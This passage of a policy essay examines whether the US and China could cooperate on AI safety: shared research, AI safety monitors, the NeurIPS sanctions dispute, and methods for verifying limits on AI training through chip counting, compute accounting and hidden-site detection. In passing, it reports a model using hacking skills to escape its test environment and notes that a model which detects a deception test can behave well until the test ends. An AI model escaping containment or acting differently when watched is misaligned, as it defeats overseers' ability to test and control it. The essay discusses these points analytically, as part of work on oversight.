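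The two governments are also more likely to agree about how great this danger is, because they can examine actual break-ins, whereas a permanent loss of control has never happened. The scientists' London statement, in Tsinghua AIR's text, adds an economic reason. It says the Chernobyl disaster "decimated the global nuclear industry" and warns that an AI catastrophe would destroy public trust in the technology. A government that cares mainly about growth could accept that argument without believing that AI might escape human control.

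Cooperation is harder when protection requires holding back a model. AISI notes that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can run similar abilities without safeguards. A rule delaying dangerous open-weight releases would give them longer, but it would mostly burden Chinese developers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each. Such attacks also threaten Chinese users, so Beijing has its own reason to want a delay. It would probably want something in return, such as early access to American models for Chinese defenders, which Washington would find hard to grant.

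Both governments also have their own hackers. If one country reports a flaw to the other to stop criminals, its own spies can no longer use it. Chen Yixin's warning about American models shows that Chinese security officials worry at least as much about the US government as about gangs.

Loss of control is in one respect a better basis for agreement than misuse, because no government gains from a system that nobody controls. But the measures against it apply to each country's own laboratories, and they are worthwhile only to a government that takes the danger seriously. Misuse is therefore the easier place to start. Some work on misuse would also help with loss of control, since the Hugging Face attack showed that a model's hacking skills can help it escape its test environment. Testing models for those skills before release would give both governments practice in judging dangerous systems.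 Screening DNA orders would save lives, but it would not help them learn whether a laboratory can control the system it is training.

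## Whether safety work can be shared and promises checked

To learn whether a rival's laboratory can control the system it is training, a government needs tests that both countries trust and a way to check what the laboratory reports. But joint research on those tests might help the rival build stronger AI, and inspectors might learn more than they need to check the reports.

### Research that rivals can share

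In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the locks as a precedent. They judge areas of AI safety research by four risks:

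- Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.
- The rival might gain more than the country that shares its knowledge.
- The work might expose other secrets. Researchers who study how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure need to know that infrastructure in detail.
- A dishonest partner might use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries run.

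Bucknall and colleagues see relatively little risk in shared protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, because these mostly record what both sides already know. They also see relatively little risk in research on verification, which usually means confirming something a developer has already stated, such as how much computation it used. They see more risk in shared infrastructure, since a joint computing cluster could also train harmful systems, and in joint evaluations, but they don't advise against either.

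Even the safer areas have problems. Inspectors who came to count the chips in a data centre would also see its security systems. The Open Skies Treaty handled a similar problem by allowing observation flights to use only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Countries have also used international standards to favour their own companies. The paper compares risks but doesn't try to measure benefits, so a government can't use it to decide whether the safest topics are worth cooperating on.

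### A testing protocol and research on safeguards

If the US and China wanted to test models for hacking ability in the same way, they could share a protocol that specifies how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how to report the result, without revealing much. The test questions are more sensitive, because the hardest ones may involve security flaws that nobody has repaired. The methods testers use to get the best performance out of a model are also sensitive, because they can improve models in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of "think step by step", which began as a simple instruction and now helps some models reason better. A precise score for a dangerous ability would also give a reckless developer a target.

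The two countries could therefore share the procedure and the testing software, while each wrote its own questions and tested its own models. An international network of AI safety institutes has already used suitable software, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, in a joint trial. But if each country kept its questions and models secret, the results would be less convincing, because Washington would have to take Beijing's word that it had tested the right model and reported the true score.

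Research on safeguards passes the four tests more easily. One kind of safeguard is a monitor, a program that watches an AI agent and stops it if it does something dangerous. Laboratories in both countries could compare how well their monitors handle the same set of attacks without explaining how they build their models. Bucknall and colleagues think this avoids many of the risks of testing the models themselves.

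The first risk remains, because a reliable monitor makes a powerful agent easier to sell and might bring it to market sooner. China might also gain more than the US, since American testers found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse than American ones. But Washington should want China to gain in this way, as it wanted locks on Soviet weapons. Safeguards that stop a Chinese model from helping a terrorist protect Americans too, at least until someone removes them from an open-weight copy. The set of attacks needs the most care. Researchers could safely share attacks that developers have already blocked, but people could use a new one that still worked against every vulnerable model.

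### The NeurIPS dispute

Scientists can share even harmless research only if they can publish together. American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017 China has also been the largest foreign partner of American researchers in AI safety, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS, a prestigious machine learning conference, published a handbook that threatened this exchange. The handbook linked to a broad US government database of sanctioned organisations, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). NeurIPS said it had to comply with American law and was "unable to accept or publish submissions" from sanctioned institutions, as quoted in The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). US agencies have sanctioned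 universities, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, as well as companies such as Huawei.

Two days later the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or provide academic services for it. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer accept applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 or recognise papers accepted there. It said it would spend the money on Chinese conferences instead, or on foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes the association's complaint that the organisers had brought "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

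The conference organisers later clarified whom the rules covered. The law may not have required a broad ban. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) notes that the US Treasury said in 2004 that ordinary peer review of a sanctioned party's work was permissible. Co-writing a paper with a sanctioned party might not be, and that is a greater obstacle to joint safety research than anything in the handbook.

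The dispute had little to do with the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe. The conference publishes its papers, so rejecting one doesn't keep its contents secret. The rule also depended on an author's employer, not on the paper's subject. It would have applied equally to a Beihang paper on shutting down an AI agent and one on making the agent stronger. The Chinese boycott was just as indiscriminate, because it also discouraged researchers at institutions that weren't sanctioned.

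### Declaring and counting chips

Suppose the two governments made a firmer promise, to report every training run above a certain size and allow none above a higher limit. Most proposals for checking such a promise start with computing hardware, which frontier developers can't do without. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, notes that large-scale use of this hardware is also detectable.

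In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into four questions: whether the developer did the training it declared, whether the resulting model met the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centres. If a rule limited only the size of training runs, the second question would be simple, because inspectors would need to know only the amount of computation.

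Each government would begin by declaring its large data centres, their owners and the number of AI chips in each. It would also have to declare how companies used them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that the limit could apply to the total calculations in a run or to the speed a group of chips can reach. Inspectors can estimate the speed by counting chips, but to check the total they also have to know how long the chips ran and what they were running.

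Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This needs no new technology, and the counting could start immediately if governments allowed it, but they have never let each other's inspectors into an AI laboratory.

Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip. A thief who extracted it could answer from a computer near the server while the chip was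 in another country.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could enable such checks through a software update. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported AI chips. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, so Beijing would probably see the checks as a way to enforce export controls before it saw them as a basis for an agreement.

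### Checking what the chips did

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could find out through compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If its owner declares 15 million chip-hours for a training run and 5 million for customer services, the inspectors have to account for the remaining 1.6 million. Power meters might show that chips were idle for those hours.

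Measurement errors limit how much this can prove. If the meters were wrong by 5%, the owner could hide about 1.1 million chip-hours, equivalent to 500 chips running the whole time. That is too little for a frontier model, but 20 such data centres could together hide the work of 10,000 chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

Inspectors would also have to check that the declared run happened. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could pick a random pair of successive copies, repeat the training between them with the declared data and code, and see whether they get roughly the same result. Researchers call this proof-of-learning. A dishonest developer might prepare fake copies that pass, so Baker and colleagues want further tests to catch them.

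Checking is difficult because the inspectors would need the model, the data and the code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a way to check without exposing them. During training, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that tie the developer to the exact contents of a file without revealing them. The developer later sends the files to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. If it sends a different file, the codes don't match. The neutral computers run the tests and release only the result.

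The codes could come from the AI chips themselves. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the output. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. But in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology, and a government could put far more resources into an attack than most hackers. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing just four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

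Separate devices on the network cables could do this instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, as raw evidence of what they did. Other methods would then have to determine whether that work was allowed. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort could produce and install external devices in perhaps as little as several months. That may be realistic for a trial, but according to the RAND paper, the best versions would require changes to proprietary hardware next to the chips, and full coverage might require millions of devices.

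### Looking for hidden data centres

All these devices are useless in an undeclared building. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret sites, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Tracking Huawei's chips would require access to Chinese factories, so chips designed by American companies would be easier to track. Inspectors would also have to trace millions of chips already sold.

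A government might hide a data centre underground, under water or in an ordinary industrial building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site could train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. But building one would require conspicuous work at sea, so a government that wanted to cheat would do better to use an industrial building, where workers and deliveries attract no attention.

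Satellites, spies or employees might reveal some of these sites. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest giving employees regular private contact with inspectors and rewards for reporting violations. A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project would still take an enormous risk, and AI may reduce the number of engineers such a project needs.

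A state that cheats will choose the method inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors have an 80% chance of catching an undeclared run in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the relevant chance is 30%. In the low-risk payoff model, a 30% chance would deter cheating if discovery came early enough to cancel the whole advantage, but not if it came halfway. Three independent detection methods with a 30% chance each would together catch about 66% of violations. They might not be independent in practice, because a state that watched its workers closely could both silence whistleblowers and mislead interviewers.

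| Task | Usable now | Not ready | Authors' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips at declared sites | Inspectors and cameras | | Immediate, given access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Check declared training | Confidential computing, with doubtful security | Network devices, reliable sensors, a neutral data centre | Perhaps several months for external devices, several years for new features inside chips (Harack and colleagues) |
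| Record chip activity with a sealed processor beside each chip | | The processor and its tamper-proof case | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Enforce detailed rules on data centres | | A complete system | Within five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |
| Find hidden sites | Intelligence, satellites, interviews, whistleblowers | Tracking of chips from factory to disposal | |
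| Let training start only with both countries' digital signatures | | No prototype, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) | |

The estimates in the table assume political will and money. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for the sealed processors in 2024, with a further $2–10 million expected for such hardware the next year. The Oxford, RAND and MIRI studies broadly agree, but this is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the studies share some authors. Scher contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage to both Oxford's and RAND's.

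### Weapons and the behaviour of software

The pledge on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen would be much harder to check. Inspectors might confirm that a drone can't fire without a person's approval, but its owner might install different software hours later. To prevent that, inspectors would need continuous access to weapons in use, and they would also learn how to defeat those weapons. Harack and colleagues rate the chances of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort. Counting chips wouldn't help much, because a model that recognises targets may need only a few. Cyberweapons would be even harder to check, since states can build them in secret and disguise who used them.

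Promises about how software behaves, such as the scientists' red line on deception, raise a different problem. Cryptography could prove that inspectors had the right model, but they would still need a test for deception, and a model that detects a test can behave well until it ends. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as in its early stages.

If the model can't recognise the test and 10,000 randomly chosen questions produce no deception, the inspectors could be 95% confident that it deceives people in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 answers. A service that answers 100 million questions a day could still give up to 30,000 deceptive answers daily. The developer could also retrain the model after the test.

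Another difficulty with banning research into self-improving AI is that much of the work consists of ideas and small experiments. Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but says that some are not ready and others might prove undesirable. Even a limit on large training runs would weaken over time, because better chips and methods let developers reach the same ability with less hardware. Baker and colleagues therefore think verification can provide time to prepare defences but can't keep a dangerous ability out of reach forever.

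### The comparison with nuclear arms control

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that researchers often compare AI chips to enriched uranium and plutonium. All three are physical, hard to make and necessary for the most dangerous products. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would similarly bring most AI chips into monitored sites. The IAEA's methods would carry over quite well to such sites. Its inspectors use sealed cameras and check buildings for hidden rooms during construction. The agency also often learns of violations from national intelligence services.

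It is harder for inspectors to tell what an AI facility is doing than what a nuclear one is doing. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could distinguish types of missile by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is no physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept as proof that an AI system is harmless. The same chip can be used to design a medicine or to help with a cyberattack. Unlike plutonium, AI can also become more powerful through better algorithms and be copied over the internet.

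Nuclear inspectors have had decades to improve their methods, while most research on verifying frontier AI dates from 2023 or later. But countries reached nuclear agreements before verification methods were perfect. The Soviet Union long refused on-site inspections, and according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the first agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spies instead. The paper argues that an international AI agency is more likely to form without China than with it, because of rivalry, fear of espionage and Chinese anger over chip controls.

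Arms control with the Soviet Union is only a partly encouraging precedent for checking an AI agreement with China. Satellites could count Soviet missile silos without Moscow's permission, and they can find many large Chinese data centres in the same way. But satellite images don't show what the chips inside are training, so a US-China agreement without inspections could limit the construction of large data centres more credibly than their use.
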